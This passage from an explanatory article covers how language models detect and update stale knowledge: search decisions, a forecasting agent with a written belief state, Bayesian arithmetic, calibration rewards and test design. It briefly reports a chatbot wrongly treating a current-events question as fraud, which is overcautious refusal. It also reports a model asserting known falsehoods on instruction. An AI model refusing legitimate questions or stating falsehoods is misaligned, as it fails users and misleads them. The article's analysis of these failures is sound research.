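Either way, the system has to suspect that its information is old before it will look for anything newer. This is where the date helps. Suppose Harwick changes its mayor every six years on average, and the model's training data ended nine months ago. If changes are equally likely at any time, the probability of at least one since then is:

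1 − e^(−0.75 ÷ 6) ≈ 12%

A search is then worthwhile if a wrong answer would be more than about 8.5 times as bad as having to search. A model that assumes no time has passed since its cutoff will put the probability at zero and never search.

Average rates of change don't help with surprises, such as the capture of a president. The best clue is the question itself. People are much more likely to ask why the United States captured Maduro if it has just happened, so a model should search when asked about an unfamiliar event. Perplexity's system instead treated the question as likely fraud. *Wired* had described the chatbots' wrong answers as expected from models with old training data. CJR disagrees, arguing that a product is defective if its company advertises live search and the product doesn't use it on a plain question about current events.

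Some published instructions encourage searching. In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4.7 to use any tool that could supply missing information before asking the user, and to search again if the first results weren't what it needed. But according to Anthropic's current overview page, *System prompts*, the company now publishes only a version used in some chats with web search turned off, so outsiders can't see what it tells its current models about when to search.

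The date also affects search quality. Google advises developers to make Gemini 3 Flash use the supplied date when it writes search queries on time-sensitive subjects. A model that treats 2024 as the current year might add "2024" to a query and find old pages that seem to confirm its mistake.

### Keeping a written forecast

Each search adds to a model's context, and models tend to use evidence less well as the context grows. Murphy designed the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF) to address this by having the model keep a short written summary of what it believes and why.

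The model starts with a yes-or-no question, the date of the forecast and an initial estimate. For questions from prediction markets, the estimate is the market price. For questions generated from datasets, it is the historical frequency of similar outcomes. At each step, the model reads what it has gathered so far and rewrites its belief state, which contains:

- a probability
- a confidence level of low, medium or high
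- the main evidence for and against the event
- questions it still wants to answer

It also explains why the probability changed and then chooses its next action, such as searching, opening a web page, retrieving data or submitting its forecast. It can take at most ten steps. The system normally averages the forecasts from five separate runs.

The record shows when a forecast moved. In one run on whether WorldAtlas would display "Gulf of America", the model started at 50% and dropped to 5% after reading that attempts to rename places usually fail. It raised its forecast to 65% after finding that President Trump had signed an order and Google Maps had changed its label. The forecast stayed there through several inconclusive searches, then fell to 28% at submission without any new search result. The model lowered it because of earlier signs that the site used static maps, which it should have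 taken into account when it found them.

Murphy tested the BLF on 400 past questions from ForecastBench, half from prediction markets and half from datasets. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 73.3 on the Brier Index, where higher is better. A simple baseline that used the market price or the historical frequency, with no language model, scored 69.9. The BLF's lead came mainly from the dataset questions, and its 2.3-point lead on market questions could be chance. On the same questions, it also beat the April 2026 version of Cassi's system by 2.4 points, but its 1.4-point lead over Grok 4.20 was within the margin of error.

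Murphy ran the same system without the belief state to isolate its effect. The model could still search and saw everything it had found, but it didn't keep a summary.

| Model | Score without belief state | Effect of adding it | Effect on market questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | +5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

The belief state clearly helped both Gemini models but had no detectable effect on GPT-5.4. Murphy does not know why, but one clue is that separate runs of each Gemini model agreed with each other much more closely when the model had the belief state. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the typical spread between runs on market questions fell from 9 percentage points to 3.

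Less random noise would improve the score even if the model understood the evidence no better, but probably not by this much. With a spread of 9 points on every question, the noise left after averaging five runs adds only about 0.002 to the Brier score, while the improvement on market questions was about 0.020. The belief state may also help the model keep using the market price. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the price it was given when it had no belief state, and better when it had one.

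Murphy also tried deleting everything except the original question, the latest summary and the newest search result. On the 92 questions with complete results, this version scored 2.4 points higher than the one with the full history, although the margin of error just included zero. The summary therefore showed no sign of having lost anything important. This is somewhat reassuring, because Li and colleagues' coin-flip experiments had shown that a summary can change how much weight a model gives to old evidence.

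Running all 400 questions five times with Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $250, or about 60 cents per question, and each question took one to eight minutes. That price is low for a forecast that somebody will act on, but the response time is too long for most chat.

### Explicit Bayesian arithmetic

In the BLF, the model simply writes down a new probability after reading the evidence, so nothing forces it to follow Bayes' rule. Murphy also built a version that calculates the probability. After each search, Gemini 3 Flash rated how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, from 0 to 10, and then how typical they would be if it were not. The system converted the two ratings into an estimated likelihood ratio and updated the forecast:

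estimated likelihood ratio = (rating if yes + 0.5) ÷ (rating if no + 0.5)

new log-odds = old log-odds + α × log of the estimated likelihood ratio

The factor α reduces the weight of each result, because several articles may repeat the same information. With ratings of 8 and 3, the likelihood ratio is 8.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 2.4. A forecast of 20% would rise to 38% at full weight and to 25% with α set to 0.35, which worked best for the most accurate version.

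All methods used the same evidence on 80 questions. The ordinary BLF scored 70.4, the best explicit calculation 65.7, and the starting estimates 63.1. The explicit calculation achieved only about a third of BLF's improvement over the starting estimates, even though Murphy had chosen α on the same questions, which should have raised its score. In one version the best α was zero, so the forecast was most accurate when the ratings had no effect on it.

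The errors come from the estimated likelihoods, because Bayes' rule is correct when its inputs are. Asking the model directly for the likelihood ratio gave even worse results, often pointing in the wrong direction. The rating scale also limits how far decisive news can move a forecast. The highest possible ratio is 10.5 ÷ 0.5 = 21, and an α of 0.35 reduces it to about 2.9. Even an official announcement that settled the question could therefore raise a 20% forecast only to 42% in one step.

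Written arithmetic did help in the earlier experiments with coin flips and medical tests, where the prompt contained the counts or error rates and the model only had to combine them correctly. With a news article, the hard part is estimating how strong the evidence is.

### Rewards for honest probabilities

Developers can also train a model to state better probabilities. In reinforcement learning, they score its answers and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends only on whether an answer is right, the model loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond binary rewards*, added a Brier penalty. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated probability of being right:

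reward = c − (q − c)²

Suppose an answer has a true probability p of being right, and the model states its confidence as q. The expected reward is p − p(1 − p) − (p − q)², which is highest when q equals p. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic penalty, work less well than the Brier penalty when combined with a reward for correctness. Suppose the model's best answer has only a 10% chance of being right. With a logarithmic penalty, giving that answer and stating 10% confidence has an expected reward of about −0.23. The model could get zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the Brier penalty, the honest answer has an expected reward of 0.01, so it remains the better choice.

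Damani and colleagues found that this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, even on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data, which is evidence that calibration transfers. But a model can be well calibrated while ignoring new evidence, so for this training to teach updating, the questions must come with evidence that should change the model's answer.

### Training on resolved events

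Real events after a model's cutoff meet that condition. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?" The questions were about events after the model's cutoff, but Mantic already knew the outcomes. Before training, Mantic's research agents gathered information on each question and put a summary in the prompt.

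The model gave a weighted mixture of scenarios for when the event might happen, and software used it to calculate the probability that the event would happen before the deadline. The reward was the Brier score. Mantic found the logarithmic score less stable, possibly because it has no limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate training.

On questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. The score is logarithmic, rescaled so that always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The increase means the typical probability (the geometric mean) the model gave to the actual outcome rose from about 65% to 69%.

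Training added 7 points with Mantic's research and forecasting tools, but only 3 without them. The model trained without them never reached the score of the untrained model that had them, so information and tools helped more than training did. The larger gain with research suggests that the model learned to use evidence better, not just how often such events happen, but the comparison doesn't prove this because the tools differed too.

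The training questions run to December 2025, months after the tournament, so the model could have learned something about later events that helped on the test, although a single reward per answer conveys very little information. The lack of any reported results from Thinking Machines outside forecasting is a bigger gap. The trained model might still treat today's date as doubtful or name a former mayor as the current one.

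### Imitating an ideal reasoner

Outcomes are a noisy way to teach updating, because a sensible forecast can turn out wrong. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models on the correct updates instead. In their task, a simulated user repeatedly chooses between flights that differ in features such as price and number of stops. The model has to infer what the user cares about and predict the next choice.

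A simple program can make the best predictions the evidence allows by assigning a probability to every possible set of preferences and using Bayes' rule to revise those probabilities after each choice. The language models improved less than they should have as they saw more choices. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to make the models imitate the program's predictions, including those that turned out wrong.

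Training on the program's predictions worked better than training on the user's actual choices. This is probably because nobody can know a user's preferences after one choice, so a model trained on the actual choices has to imitate guesses that the evidence doesn't support. The program's predictions show how much can be inferred at each stage.

The improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and online shopping, which the models had not seen in training, but these tasks also involve inferring preferences from choices. The method also needs a task simple enough for a program to calculate the ideal answer, which nobody can do for a newspaper article. For date disbelief, a narrower fix may be enough, since replacing a few hundred training responses about dates removed it in Gemini 3 Flash.

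### Better updating or more obedience?

A developer can make a model follow the documents it is given by instructing it to. Google suggests an instruction that includes the words "Treat the provided context as the absolute limit of truth". This should prevent many stale answers if the document is correct and current, but if the document is false, the model has been told to ignore the knowledge that could expose the error. The five models Jeripity Venkata tested nearly always repeated false claims under a similar instruction, and the JuICE intervention has the same weakness.

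A model can also repeat a claim without accepting it. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is more willing than other recent Claude models to follow system prompt instructions to assert things it knows to be false. A test that only checks whether the answer matches the prompt would count this as successful updating.

A test needs evidence of varying quality to detect the difference. Suppose it contains equal numbers of newspaper reports, forum posts and anonymous notes, each saying that a town has a new mayor. The claim is true in 95% of the newspaper reports, 50% of the forum posts and 5% of the notes. The table gives the average Brier score (lower is better) for four ways of answering.

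| Model's behaviour | Newspaper reports only | All three sources |
|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the claim (100%) | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Always rejects it (0%) | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Always says 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Judges by the source (95%, 50%, 5%) | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The model that accepts every report scores almost the same as the one that judges each source when the test uses only newspaper reports. When the test uses all three sources, the model that accepts every report does no better than one that rejects every report, and both do worse than one that always gives a probability of 50%. If developers used these scores as a training reward, they would need all three sources to teach the model to weigh evidence.

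If reports differ only in their source, a model could learn to trust anything that looks like a newspaper. Some reports should therefore be forgeries, with clues such as an impossible date or a conflict with a more reliable source. The test should also include claims about things that can't change, such as a person's birthplace, so that the model has to consider the claim as well as the source. The model's probability should not change when a report is repeated word for word or when a user objects without giving a reason.

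Sun and colleagues found that the instructions also matter, so the prompt should ask what is true, not what the document states. A follow-up task, such as drafting the invitation from the new mayor of Harwick, would show whether the model uses what it has accepted. The test should use different sources and subjects from those in training. Otherwise, a good score may only mean that the model has learned which kinds of documents the developers made reliable.

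Training on questions about real events already discourages gullibility to some extent, because the outcome determines the reward and a model that believes every rumour will lose points. But most articles used in such training are honest attempts to report the news, so a model trained on them may still be easy to fool with a forged one.
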